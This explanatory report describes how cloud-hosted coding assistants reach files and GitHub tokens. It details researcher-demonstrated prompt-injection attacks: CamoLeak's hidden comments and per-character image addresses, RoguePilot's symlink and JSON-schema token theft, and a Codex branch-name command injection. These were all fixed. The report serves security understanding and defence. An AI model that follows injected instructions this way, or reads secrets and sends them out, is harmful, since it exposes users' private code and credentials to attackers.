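# Credential and code exposure through cloud-hosted coding assistants

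## How a coding assistant reaches files, repositories and credentials

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use a large language model to suggest, explain or write software. The model runs on a provider's servers, so with every request the assistant sends the developer's question and any code it has selected as relevant. The context is all the text the model receives for one request. Early assistants only suggested code, but a newer kind, the coding agent, also runs commands and changes files.

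A repository holds a project's code and its history, and most repositories have secrets stored nearby. A secret, or credential, is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system such as a database or cloud account. An assistant that can read the code can often read these secrets too. An assistant that works with GitHub, a site where many developers keep their repositories, also needs its own credential.

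### Four places an assistant can run

What an assistant can reach depends mostly on where it runs. The oldest setting is the code editor, such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), where the assistant runs under the developer's own account on the computer. Completion, the suggested text that appears as someone types, at first used only the code before the cursor. GitHub (2023) described adding the code after the cursor and matching pieces of other files open in the editor. Its engineers found that a very low bar for what counts as a match gave the best suggestions, and that the extra context raised users' acceptance of suggestions by 5 percent. Sending more code can therefore improve the product, and what a vendor calls "relevant" context may include code that is only loosely related. Copilot Chat also adds context, such as open files or repository data, to the question before sending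 it, according to GitHub.

In *I put GitHub Copilot Behind a MITM Proxy. Here's What I found*, Rafael (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI engineering, examined the data Copilot sends out. Rafael routed VS Code's traffic through a tool that sits between a program and its server and decrypts the data passing between them. Copilot sent recent edits, which included text from files other than the one on screen. These could include a .env file, where projects commonly keep passwords. This was one engineer's inspection of one installation, with no attacker involved.

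Editors now also have an agent mode. Agents in VS Code can read files, edit code, run terminal commands and call outside services, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. VS Code can ask the developer before an agent edits a sensitive file, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that this does not restrict reading. Similarly, Cursor, a rival editor, requires approval by default for terminal commands but not for reading or searching files.

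Chat on github.com works through the user's signed-in account and can draw on the repositories that account can open, including private ones. The code is already on GitHub's servers and goes from there to the model, so only the typed question leaves the developer's machine. The chat cannot read the developer's disk, so it has no access to a .env file stored there unless somebody has uploaded it.

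An agent in the terminal, the window where developers type commands, has the widest access. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI run as ordinary programs under the developer's login, so the operating system normally lets them open any file the developer can. The agent's own software sets narrower limits. According to GitHub's configuration guide, Copilot CLI can by default access the folder where the developer started it, its subfolders, and the system's temporary folder. It needs approval to access web addresses.

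The guide describes several gaps in these limits. Copilot CLI finds file paths in a command by looking for text that resembles a path, and it can miss one in a complicated command. It also misses web addresses that a command reads from a file. A developer who sees one harmless use of the delete command and allows the command for the session has allowed every other use of it in that session. The `--allow-all` option, also available as `--yolo`, turns off the checks on tools, paths and addresses together.

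In this setting, the machine sends out the prompt, the files the agent has opened, the output of the agent's commands, and anything those commands transmit themselves. Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send and where to*, a traffic test of seven coding agents, recorded a call to Amazon's identity service to look up the account behind the tester's own Amazon cloud credentials. The tester's prompt had led to the call, so it was not a leak, but it shows that an agent can use a cloud login already on the machine. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* states that an attacker who compromises a local agent running without isolation can steal any data on the workstation, including personal files.

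The cloud container is the most confined of the four. Copilot cloud agent works on a temporary machine that GitHub creates for the task and destroys afterwards, using GitHub Actions, its system for automated jobs such as builds and tests. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gives a limit of 59 minutes, one repository and one branch (a separate line of changes). The agent has its own permissions rather than all of the developer's. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it cannot open other repositories or push changes directly to the main branch, and it receives only the secrets added to its environment. The developer's machine sends little more than the instruction. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) lists Claude and Codex among the outside agents that also work directly in GitHub repositories.

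A firewall also restricts the cloud agent's outgoing connections. According to GitHub's firewall guide, it covers only the processes that the agent starts through its command tool, not MCP servers or the setup steps that a repository's maintainers have configured. An MCP server is a program that gives a model tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, usually with the user's own credentials. GitHub runs one for its own site and writes in its bug bounty rules that this server "can reach whatever you can reach".

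Administrators can use a setting called content exclusion to tell Copilot to ignore named files or repositories. Copilot cloud agent does not honour it, and GitHub acknowledges in its overview that the agent can see and change the excluded files. In the comments under a November post by Microsoft (2025), a reader pointed out that, according to GitHub's documentation, the setting also did not cover the terminal agent or the editor's agent mode. A Microsoft employee agreed that this was an important limitation. The setting thus dates from a time when assistants made suggestions, and GitHub had not extended it to the modes in which they act.

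### Where the secrets are

The .env file is the most exposed of the places where developers usually keep secrets. It is a plain text file in the project folder with one setting per line, such as the database address, the database password or the key for a payment service. Developers are supposed to tell Git, the program that tracks a repository's history, to leave this file out. That instruction keeps the file off GitHub but does not stop an agent running in the same folder from reading it. If someone commits a secret by mistake, it stays in the repository's history even after the line is deleted.

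Environment variables are named values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts and normally passes on to every other program it launches. One short command prints them all. Many tools, including Copilot CLI, look for their credentials there. GitHub's *Authentication errors* lists the three variables that Copilot CLI checks for a GitHub token: `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN`, `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

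Command-line tools also save credentials so that users don't have to log in each time. Copilot CLI puts its token in the operating system's credential store. If it finds none, it writes the token to a plain text file in a folder under the user's home directory, according to GitHub's *Command-line commands*. GitHub CLI, an older tool for working with GitHub from the terminal, keeps credentials in its own folder. Copilot CLI also reads that folder, according to Agent Safehouse's *GitHub Copilot CLI*, an analysis of what the agent accesses on a computer.

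Build settings are the last common place where a coding assistant can find credentials. An automated job that publishes a new version of a program needs the publishing key, so maintainers store such keys in the repository's settings on GitHub, which passes them to the job when it runs. The keys never appear in the code, but a coding agent running in the job can read any keys passed to it.

### What each GitHub token opens

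An access token is a string that a program presents in place of a password, with set permissions and often an expiry time. GitHub issues several kinds, which differ widely in what they can access and how long they last, so the damage from a stolen token depends heavily on its kind.

A user creates a personal access token, which can never do more than its owner can. The older "classic" version gives access to every repository the owner can reach, while the newer "fine-grained" version can be limited to one repository. GitHub issues an OAuth token when a user clicks "authorize" in a browser to let an application act for them. An installation token belongs to a GitHub App, which is software that an owner has installed on chosen repositories. The GITHUB_TOKEN is an installation token that GitHub creates for each build job. The table draws on GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, *Token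 expiration and revocation*, reference list of credential types and page on the GITHUB_TOKEN.

| Token | Reach | Lifetime | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal access token, classic | All of the owner's repositories and those of the owner's organizations, within broad permission groups | No expiry unless the owner sets one; GitHub removes it after a year without use | With the usual repository permission, copy and alter all that private code for months |
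| Personal access token, fine-grained | One owner's repositories, or a selection of them, with specific permissions | Up to a year, or no expiry | Act on the selected repositories only, within those permissions |
| OAuth token | Whatever the user granted to the application | Long-lived; GitHub revokes it after a year without use | Act as the user, within that grant |
| App installation token | Repositories where the owner installed the app | One hour | Use the app's permissions there until the hour is up |
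| GITHUB_TOKEN in a build job | The repository that contains the job | Ends with the job; at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines, 24 on the owner's | Read or change that repository, as far as the job's permissions allow |

GitHub Apps can also act for a user, with access tokens that expire after eight hours by default. A refresh token that lasts six months can renew them, so someone who steals both can keep access for much longer than eight hours.

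Developers still use broad tokens because they are convenient. *GitHub Tokens for GitHub CLI* (Suominen, 2026) compares the options for that tool and lists the browser login as full access with no expiry. It describes the classic token as having "Zero compatibility surprises". Fine-grained tokens are less compatible. For example, they cannot cover two organizations at once or contribute to a public repository where the user is not a member. To encourage adoption, GitHub dropped mandatory expiry for fine-grained tokens on personal projects, though organizations kept a default limit of 366 days (*New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs*, 2024). An agent that uses the login already on a developer's machine will therefore often have much more access than its task needs.

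Since July 2026, Copilot CLI can log in within build jobs using the job's own GITHUB_TOKEN, so maintainers no longer have to store a personal token in the build settings for it (GitHub, 2026). This removes a long-lived secret from a place where thieves look for one. The GITHUB_TOKEN is short-lived, but a script can copy a repository in seconds, before the token expires. GitHub offers no way to revoke the token by hand. It does stop most actions taken with the token from starting further build jobs, a rule meant to prevent endless loops that also hinders intruders. Codespaces, the development machines that GitHub hosts in the cloud, also receive a GITHUB_TOKEN.

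GitHub automatically revokes a valid personal, OAuth or app token that someone uploads to a public repository, and anyone who finds a leaked personal or OAuth token can report it for revocation without logging in. Both measures depend on GitHub or someone else finding the token, so neither takes effect if a thief receives it privately.

### One request, from keystroke to model and back

A developer might type "fix the failing login test" into Copilot CLI and paste an error log below it. If the log includes the program's database address and password, the request already contains a secret.

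Copilot CLI then assembles the first prompt from the developer's request, the project's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and any files the developer has pointed to. In an editor, the prompt could also include open files and recent edits. If any of these files contains a hardcoded password, the prompt includes that too.

The prompt leaves the machine over an encrypted connection. In VS Code, the request goes first to a Copilot proxy, an intermediate server that may clean it up or enforce usage limits, and then to the model (Microsoft, 2025). Elsewhere, Microsoft says this proxy runs in its Azure cloud and mentions checks for toxic language and attempted attacks. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the prompt in transit, but the provider can still read it because its servers need the text in readable form. The provider's contract terms govern how long it may keep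 the text and whether it may train on it.

The model's first reply is unlikely to be a fix, because the test is not yet in its context. Instead, it returns a tool request to run the test command. Copilot CLI runs the command on the developer's machine, after asking for approval if the settings require it, and adds the output to the context. Failing tests often print the settings they ran with, and a failed login may print the password it tried, so a secret can enter the context even if nobody opened a file that contains one.

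The model may next request the test file, the login code, and then the configuration that the login code loads, including the .env file. This is normal behavior, since a wrong key can make a login test fail and a human colleague would check it too. After each request, the agent adds the new material to the context and sends it back to the model. If the agent also looks up the issue, the posted report of the failure, it adds that text to the context too. On a public repository, the issue's author can be a stranger.

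Once the test passes, the agent saves the change and may also upload it and open a pull request, a proposed code change that other people can read. If the agent has copied a working key into the test file, the change includes that key. Some data may also remain after the session ends. In the VS Code version, Rafael found a local database of earlier prompts and responses and saw the model query it through tool calls, so a secret from one task could reappear in the context of another.

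### Prompt injection

The stranger's issue is itself a risk, because its text may contain instructions to the model, alongside the bug report or in place of it. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it to make the model follow the author's instructions instead of the user's. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, classes this form as "indirect" because the attacker never interacts with the agent and only prepares something that the agent will later retrieve. Web pages and documents can also carry such instructions, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that the results of the agent's own tools can too.

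Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", traces the weakness in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) to the way a model takes in text. The user's request, the source files and the stranger's issue all end up in a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and the model can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from. He named the attack after SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can defeat SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such second channel. Developers label which text came from the user and which from a file, and they train models to give the user priority, but the labels are just more text in the same sequence, and the training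 makes the model likely to favor the user without guaranteeing it. An attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

Filters have the same weakness. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security because an attacker only needs the other 5 percent. Copilot cloud agent removes hidden characters, a common way to conceal instructions from human readers, but not visible instructions. Willison's post dates from June 2025, and models have changed considerably since. However, GitHub's bounty rules still describe whatever the agent reads as untrusted input, and GitHub pays nothing for a report that shows only that such text can steer Copilot. A researcher has to demonstrate a concrete consequence, such as data crossing from one repository to another.

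GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reports an internal security assessment of Copilot's agent mode. Malicious text in an issue or pull request could have leaked the developer's local GitHub tokens, exposed sensitive files or run code without confirmation. These were a researcher's demonstrations, not thefts, and GitHub and the VS Code team have addressed the flaws.

### Three conditions for theft

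An injected instruction can do damage without stealing anything, for instance by making the agent delete files or alter code. Theft requires three conditions, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. Anyone who can put text in front of such an agent can make it send private data out.

The last condition covers more than upload commands. Exfiltration means moving data to a place where an attacker can read it. If the assistant's window loads an image from a web address, that address can contain the stolen text. A link that the user clicks or a pull request on a public repository can also carry the data out. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server. Researchers had shown that an agent using it could read a stranger's issue in a public repository, fetch data from a private one and publish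 that data in a pull request. GitHub's bounty rules do not treat steering an agent this way as a defect in the server, as long as the server returns only what the user's token is allowed to access.

Kim and colleagues' survey uses a framework similar to the trifecta. They rate agents on seven design features, including how much an agent relies on outside data, how sensitive the data it can reach is, and what actions it can take, and they argue that flexibility in each adds risk. They identify code execution and workspace tampering as the primary risks for coding agents, and link data theft through injection more closely with agents that browse the web. That division seems too sharp for a coding agent that routinely reads GitHub issues and fetches web pages.

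Vendors had promptly fixed nearly all of the earlier attacks that Willison lists, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This makes sense because people use coding assistants for their access to private data and outside text. The same reasoning explains the design of Copilot cloud agent, which is heavily exposed to other people's issues but can leak only one repository and runs behind a firewall. Copilot CLI has no comparable barrier unless the user chooses the sandbox described in GitHub's configuration guide, which isolates the agent's commands. Without it, the main safeguard is the approval prompt, and vendors are asking for fewer approvals. Copilot CLI has a mode in which a language model approves the requests it rates as safe. According to Willison's collection of posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which spares users most of these prompts,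 the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can also undo a vendor's fix without noticing, by connecting an MCP server that gives data a new way out.

An accidental leak requires only access to private data and a way to send it out. For example, an agent can read a key from a .env file, write it into a test to make the test pass, and push the result to a public repository. This publishes the key without any attacker or malicious text in the agent's context.

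## Copilot Chat and private repositories: the CamoLeak flaw

In February 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to GitHub that Copilot Chat in VS Code could leak a conversation through an image. Chat assistants format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that can include an image's web address. The editor fetched these images as soon as it displayed an answer, without a click. *GitHub Copilot Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the attack. He placed instructions in a source file, and when a user asked Copilot about the file, the model wrote an image address on Rehberger's server with details from earlier in the conversation appended. When the editor requested the image, it sent those details to him.

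This was a researcher's demonstration. GitHub replied in March that the bug was valid and already known to it, and on 12 June it confirmed a fix. Rehberger thought the chat had stopped displaying Markdown images altogether, while Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, wrote that GitHub had blocked images from untrusted domains. Either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack, but blocking only untrusted domains leaves trusted ones open. A year later, another researcher got data out of the chat on github.com through a domain that GitHub owns.

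Data leaks through image loading were common at the time. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) lists eleven products in which he had found and reported one, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* describes nearly the same attack on Continue, a coding assistant that runs in the editor. In a test in *Takedown* (2025), a coding agent read a malicious issue, opened a file outside its project and leaked an API key through its diagram renderer, which could also load images. To prevent such leaks, a vendor therefore has to find every part of its product that loads images.

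### A comment that only the assistant reads

Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, found the github.com flaw in June 2025 and published it on 8 October. His report, *CamoLeak*, rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws.

The attack starts with a pull request. GitHub lets users include Markdown comments that do not appear on the rendered page, and Mayraz put instructions to Copilot in one of these in the pull request's description. The repository's owner was notified of the pull request, but the notification did not show the comment. Mayraz then logged in as a different user, opened the page and asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request. The chat received the full description, including the comment, and followed the instructions. Anyone else who opened the chat on that page would have been exposed in the same way.

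Copilot Chat can open whatever its user can. Mayraz's second account had access to a private repository in a private organization, so the chat was able to follow the hidden instructions and look up text there. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without access uses a program that has legitimate access. The attacker needed no password or token from the victim, only permission to submit a pull request, which strangers usually have on a public repository.

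The attacker still needed a way to receive the private text. In an early version of the attack, Copilot encoded the text and attached it to a link, which sent the text only if the victim clicked it. An image would remove the need for a click, but GitHub's website had two defences against leaks through images.

### What GitHub had done about images

A content security policy is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to tell the browser where it may load scripts, images and other material from. GitHub (2016) explained that its own policy covered images because an attacker could insert an unfinished image tag into a page. The browser would then treat everything up to the next quotation mark as part of the image's address and send that text, including any secrets in it, to the attacker's server. If the policy does not list that server, the browser does not make the request.

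Developers nevertheless want to show images from other sites in their project descriptions and pull requests. GitHub handles these with Camo, a proxy that fetches each image and serves it from a GitHub domain. GitHub's *Proxying User Images* (2014) mentions Camo's more modest original purposes of avoiding browser warnings about insecure content and keeping readers' browser details from outside sites.

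GitHub made Camo part of its defence against data theft after asking the security firm Cure53 to look for ways around its policy. Cure53 showed that an attacker could receive stolen text through two outside services still on the list of allowed image sources, Google Analytics and the profile-picture service Gravatar. GitHub removed both from the list and sent Gravatar's pictures through Camo (GitHub, 2017).

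Camo fetches only addresses that GitHub has signed. When GitHub prepares Markdown for display, it replaces each external image address with a Camo address that contains the original and a signature, a code that GitHub computes from the original with a secret key. If anyone alters the original address, the signature no longer matches and Camo refuses to fetch the image, so an attacker cannot add a stolen password to an approved address. GitHub reasoned that an attacker would have to know the whole address before inserting it, and therefore could not include a secret they had yet to learn.

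### One approved address per character

That reasoning holds only if the secret has to be inside an address, and Mayraz put it in the order of the addresses instead. He set up a server that answered every request with a transparent one-pixel image, and gave each letter and symbol its own address on that server. He submitted these addresses to GitHub's public API, which returned a signed Camo version of each, as it does for any Markdown with outside images. He put the resulting table in the hidden comment, along with instructions for Copilot to spell out the private text in images as a small game.

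Suppose the private text is the password `moon7`. Copilot finds the address for `m` in the table and writes it into its answer, then does the same for `o`, `o`, `n` and `7`. The browser requests five images from a GitHub domain, which the policy allows. Camo verifies the five signatures and fetches the images from the attacker's server, which logs requests for m, o, o, n and 7 in that order. The images are transparent, so the victim doesn't see them.

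Camo keeps copies of images, according to GitHub's documentation, so the request for the second `o` might never reach the attacker. Mayraz had Copilot add a new random number to the end of each Camo address to make each request look new. The signature still matched because it covers only the original address.

Both defences worked as GitHub had designed them. A signature shows that GitHub produced an address, and GitHub will do so for anybody. In 2017 this was safe enough, because an attacker who slipped text into a page would have needed a script to read a secret and pick out the matching addresses, and the policy blocked outside scripts. Copilot could do this without a script, because it could read the private text and the table of addresses and write the answer that the browser displayed.

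The traffic also looked like ordinary image loading because it went through GitHub's own domain, as the security vendor BlackFog points out. A company that monitored its employees' connections for unfamiliar addresses would have seen nothing unusual.

### What came out, and how much could

Mayraz extracted the text of an issue and credentials from private repositories. The issue described a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet. To find credentials, he had Copilot search the victim's entire codebase for "AWS_KEY", a typical name for an Amazon cloud credential, and send out what it found. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that this yielded Amazon cloud keys.

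Mayraz did not say how much text the method could leak, but the address format sets a rough limit. In an example GitHub published in 2017, a 64-character picture address becomes a Camo address of about 200 characters, and Copilot had to write out one Camo address for every character it leaked. Leaking a 40-character Amazon secret key would therefore take about 8,000 characters of output. A source file of 10,000 characters would take about two million, far more than a chat answer can hold. A shorter server name would shorten each address, but the signature and Camo's domain alone take up about 75 characters. The model also had to copy each signature exactly, since Camo would reject an address with a wrong digit in its signature, and that character would be missing from the log.

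BlackFog likewise describes the attack as suited to short, valuable strings rather than bulk data. The title of Mayraz's report says that the flaw "Leaks Private Source Code", which is true of a passage of code but hardly of a whole repository. This limit matters less to an attacker looking for credentials, because Copilot does the searching and the attacker has to extract only the key. One cloud key can then open systems that hold far more data than the images could carry.

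All of this was a researcher's demonstration, though some later accounts present it differently. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* describes attackers stealing data, but cites Mayraz's own report as evidence. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*, an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, classes the case as an incident that led to "realized or imminent harm", also based on the demonstration.

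VPNCentral also gives the flaw the wrong CVE number, the identifier under which public catalogues list a vulnerability. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59145 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the number refers to malware added to the JavaScript package color-name in September 2025, after GitHub had fixed CamoLeak. Mayraz's report gives no CVE number.

### What switching images off fixed

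GitHub told Mayraz on 14 August 2025 that it had fixed the flaw. He says it did so by disabling images in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek reported only that GitHub no longer allowed the use of Camo to leak sensitive information.

Switching images off was a sound choice. Restricting images to trusted domains would not have helped, since Camo's domain is one of them, and GitHub could hardly stop signing outside images without breaking images across its site. Users lost little, because a chat about code seldom needs outside images. The fix also does not depend on how the model behaves, since the browser does not fetch the images even if an attacker gets Copilot to write a series of image addresses.

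However, the fix does not address the instructions themselves. Before he worked out the image trick, Mayraz had made Copilot recommend a malicious software package to another user. Neither that attack nor the link version of the theft needed images. Neither Mayraz nor SecurityWeek mentions a change to links. Vulners' *GitHub*, a short summary of a Copilot leak report, describes a fix that limited images to trusted domains and added warnings about links, but the summary is undated and may concern a different flaw. A warning would still leave the decision to a user who has just asked Copilot for help and has some reason to trust its answer.

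GitHub could also have removed the hidden comments before the model saw them. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), published eight days before the CamoLeak fix, reports that GitHub was already stripping such comments from issues before passing them to Copilot's coding agent, a separate product. The security firm therefore had to find another way to hide instructions from a project's maintainers.

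Later evidence suggests that stripping invisible comments is worth doing. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, 19 of which tried to steal secrets. All 43 were in invisible comments, but the researchers didn't check those pages for other kinds of hidden text. They did check project README files for other tricks, such as invisible characters, as well as comments. Of the 107 repositories whose README files had text aimed at agents, 105 hid it in comments.

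Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, and no model carried out any once the comments were removed. The low success rate is encouraging, but these attacks were texts that strangers had left on GitHub, some of them crude, whereas Mayraz refined his instructions against the actual product until they worked. Stripping comments would also disrupt the many projects that use them to coordinate their own agents; Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 such messages. Nor does it stop instructions in plain view, which a user may well not read before asking the assistant for a summary.

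GitHub's bounty rules now list "invisible" injection through pull request descriptions as a known technique, though a flaw like CamoLeak could still qualify for a reward because it exposed data from private repositories.

STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) lists another leak in the editor's chat, CVE-2026-50519. An insecure default setting let an outsider obtain information over the network if the user took some action. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 6.5, and the listing records no exploitation. It is unclear whether images were involved again, because the published description omits how the information was sent out.

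## GitHub tokens stolen from cloud workspaces: Codespaces and OpenAI Codex

CamoLeak took credentials out of repositories. The machines that GitHub and OpenAI host for developers also hold a credential, a GitHub token they receive at startup so they can download the code. In February and March 2026, two groups of researchers published ways to steal that token, one from a GitHub Codespace and the other from OpenAI's Codex. Both attacks were demonstrations, and GitHub and OpenAI have fixed the flaws.

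### The token in a Codespace

A Codespace runs VS Code, Copilot and a copy of the repository on a virtual machine in the cloud. According to GitHub's security guide, it receives a new token every time it starts, and the token lasts for a typical working day. A developer who can change the repository gets a token that can read and write to it. Someone with only read access gets a token that can copy the code. If that person then saves a change, GitHub creates a fork, a separate copy under their own account, and lets the token write to the fork. The token's permissions usually cover just one repository, according to a GitHub troubleshooting page. This follows least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs.

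GitHub's firewalls block incoming connections to a Codespace but allow outgoing ones, so a program running inside can send data to any server. GitHub advises developers to open only repositories they know and trust, but that would not have helped against the Codespaces attack, which its discoverers named RoguePilot. The attack came from an issue, which a stranger can usually post, so the victim could trust the repository and everyone who worked on it and still be attacked.

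### RoguePilot, link by link

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the cloud security company Orca Security, described the attack in February (The Hacker News, 2026). Developers can open a Codespace from several places on GitHub, including a pull request, a commit or an issue. According to Orca Security, when a developer opened one from an issue, Copilot immediately received the issue's description as a prompt, so a stranger's text could reach the model before the developer typed anything.

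Nisimi tested this by taking an ordinary request for a dark mode and adding a harmless instruction to talk like a pirate, which Copilot followed. Anyone reading the issue would have noticed the instruction, but GitHub also allows invisible comments in issues, as it does in the pull requests that Mayraz used for CamoLeak.

Steering Copilot was not enough to get the token. A Codespace keeps the token in an environment variable and in an internal file outside the repository's folder. Copilot's agent software was supposed to keep its file tools inside that folder. This limit was set in program code rather than in an instruction to the model, so no wording in an issue could override it.

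Nisimi got around the limit with a symbolic link, a small file that contains only the location of another file. A program that opens the link normally gets the other file's contents. Git stores such links with the rest of a project, so anyone who can submit a pull request can include one. Nisimi had prepared a pull request with a link to the internal file that held the token. The instructions in the issue asked Copilot to check out this pull request, which means loading its files into the Codespace. This looked routine because the issue referred to the pull request.

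The link was now inside the repository's folder, where Copilot could open files. The software did not check where the link led, so Copilot opened it and read the token.

The order of these steps mattered because GitHub has a safeguard for pull requests from strangers. When a developer opens a Codespace from a stranger's pull request to a public repository, GitHub withholds the developer's other secrets and issues a token that can only reach the stranger's fork and open pull requests on the original project. In RoguePilot, the developer opened the Codespace from an issue, on the main branch, so its token had the developer's normal rights to the repository. Copilot loaded the pull request only afterwards.

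Nisimi extracted the token through a VS Code feature for JSON, a text format that many programs use for settings. A JSON file can give the web address of a schema, a description of the entries the file should contain. VS Code downloads the schema to spot mistakes and suggest entries, and Codespaces had this feature switched on by default. Copilot, still following the instructions in the issue, created a JSON file with a schema address on Nisimi's server and the token appended to that address. VS Code requested the address as soon as the file existed, which sent the token to Nisimi's server.

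As in the image attacks on Copilot Chat, the model writes an address and other software fetches it. But a Codespace had no equivalent of Camo's signatures, so a single request could carry the entire token. The developer only had to click the button on the issue to start coding in agent mode. Copilot did not need approval to create the file, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Issues Abused in Copilot Attack Leading to Repository Takeover*.

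Orca describes the result as a full repository takeover, which is accurate if the victim has write access. A token stolen from someone with only read access to a public repository could do little more than copy public code. Issues are a good way to reach victims with write access, since the people who open an issue to fix it are often the project's maintainers.

### Which links GitHub changed

RoguePilot depended on every step in this chain, so GitHub could have stopped it by blocking any one of them. Orca writes that GitHub responded promptly and worked with Orca's researchers on the fix. SecurityWeek and The Hacker News also report that the flaw is fixed, but none of the three specifies which steps GitHub changed. This matters because an attacker could use any unchanged steps in a different attack.

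Orca's recommendations cover most of the attack chain. It advises vendors to stop prompting agents automatically with text from issues, to keep agents from following links that lead outside the workspace, and to disable or tightly restrict schema downloads. Stopping the automatic prompt is probably the least important of these, because a developer who opens a Codespace from an issue is likely to ask Copilot about that issue anyway, and Copilot would then read the same text. Checking where a link leads, or refusing to contact unknown servers, works regardless of what the model has read.

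Nisimi knew the schema download technique from earlier work with Ari Marzouk, another security researcher, in which they found the same weakness in the editor Cursor. Cursor responded by turning schema downloads off by default. VS Code, on which Cursor is based, later added a setting that allows schema downloads only from a list of trusted domains.

In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complains that with the feature switched off, the editor no longer checks or completes even basic project files. A member of the Cursor team replies that users can turn downloads back on for projects they trust, but agrees that this does not restrict which files the agent can read. An agent working in a trusted project could still read a secret from another folder and send it out. Both consider a list of trusted domains the better solution, although Cursor had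 not yet adopted VS Code's version and gave no date. Such a list can still fail if it includes a domain that relays requests to an attacker, which is how CamoLeak got past one.

Many other editor features can serve the same purpose. In December 2025 Marzouk published more than 30 flaws in AI coding editors and extensions, including Copilot, under the name IDEsaster. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features to steal data or run code. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying he was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every editor he tested. Developers had built features such as automatic schema downloads for human users, who are unlikely to put a password in a schema address, but an agent will sometimes do so if injected instructions tell it to.

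### A branch name that ran as a command

Codex also works on a hosted machine. The user picks a repository and a branch and describes a task. OpenAI's service then starts a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Before the agent begins work, the container uses the user's GitHub token to download the repository. Phantom Labs, the research team of the security company BeyondTrust, found that this setup step could expose the token to an attacker.

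The flaw was a command injection, a type of bug much older than language models. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, gives some characters a special meaning. A semicolon, for example, separates commands. Suppose a program builds a download command by pasting in the name of a branch. If the name is `main;date`, the shell downloads `main` and then runs `date`, a harmless command that prints the time. Anyone who can choose the branch name can therefore choose a command for the machine to run.

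Codex pasted the branch name into its set-up commands without checking it, according to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*. A command that researchers put in the branch name ran while the container was downloading the repository. The container was using the GitHub token in readable form during the download, so the command could capture the token and send it to a server the researchers controlled.

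Phantom Labs researcher Tyler Jespersen told The Hacker News (2026) that an attacker could put such a command into the request that creates a Codex task. This alone would only let users attack their own containers, so to reach other people, the researchers created a real GitHub branch with a malicious name and waited for Codex to work on it. Most commands need spaces, but GitHub does not allow ordinary spaces in branch names, so they used a built-in shell variable that the shell replaces with a space.

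A developer might notice a command in a branch name, so the researchers began the name with "main", the usual name of a project's principal branch, followed by 94 ideographic spaces. The ideographic space is a wide blank character used in Chinese and Japanese text. Git allows it in branch names, unlike the ordinary space. The blanks pushed the rest of the name out of view, so the Codex interface appeared to show a branch called "main". The unusual characters would have caused a shell error, so the researchers also added a short piece of shell code to suppress it.

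### One branch, many users

The attacker needed permission to create a branch in the repository, which strangers to the project do not have. A dishonest colleague would have that permission, and so would someone who had taken over a contributor's account. RoguePilot required only permission to post an issue and a pull request.

But one branch could expose many people's tokens. Everyone who works in a shared repository can see its branches, and each person who started a Codex task on the attacker's branch would have sent the attacker their own token. An attacker with sufficient rights could also make it the default branch, which Codex users would be more likely to select. Open-source projects have contributors from many companies, so a single repository could expose people whose employers had no other connection.

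The stolen token also worked beyond that repository, giving read and write access to the victim's "entire codebase", according to Kinnaird McQuade, BeyondTrust's chief security architect. A thief could have created malicious branches in the victim's other repositories and waited for Codex users there, so the attack could in principle have spread from project to project. BeyondTrust called it a "scalable attack path" into companies' systems.

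The attack also worked when a developer asked for a review by mentioning @codex in a pull request comment, without starting a task from the Codex interface. Codex starts a separate container for the review, and the researchers showed that the malicious branch name worked there too. This gave them an installation token rather than the user's own.

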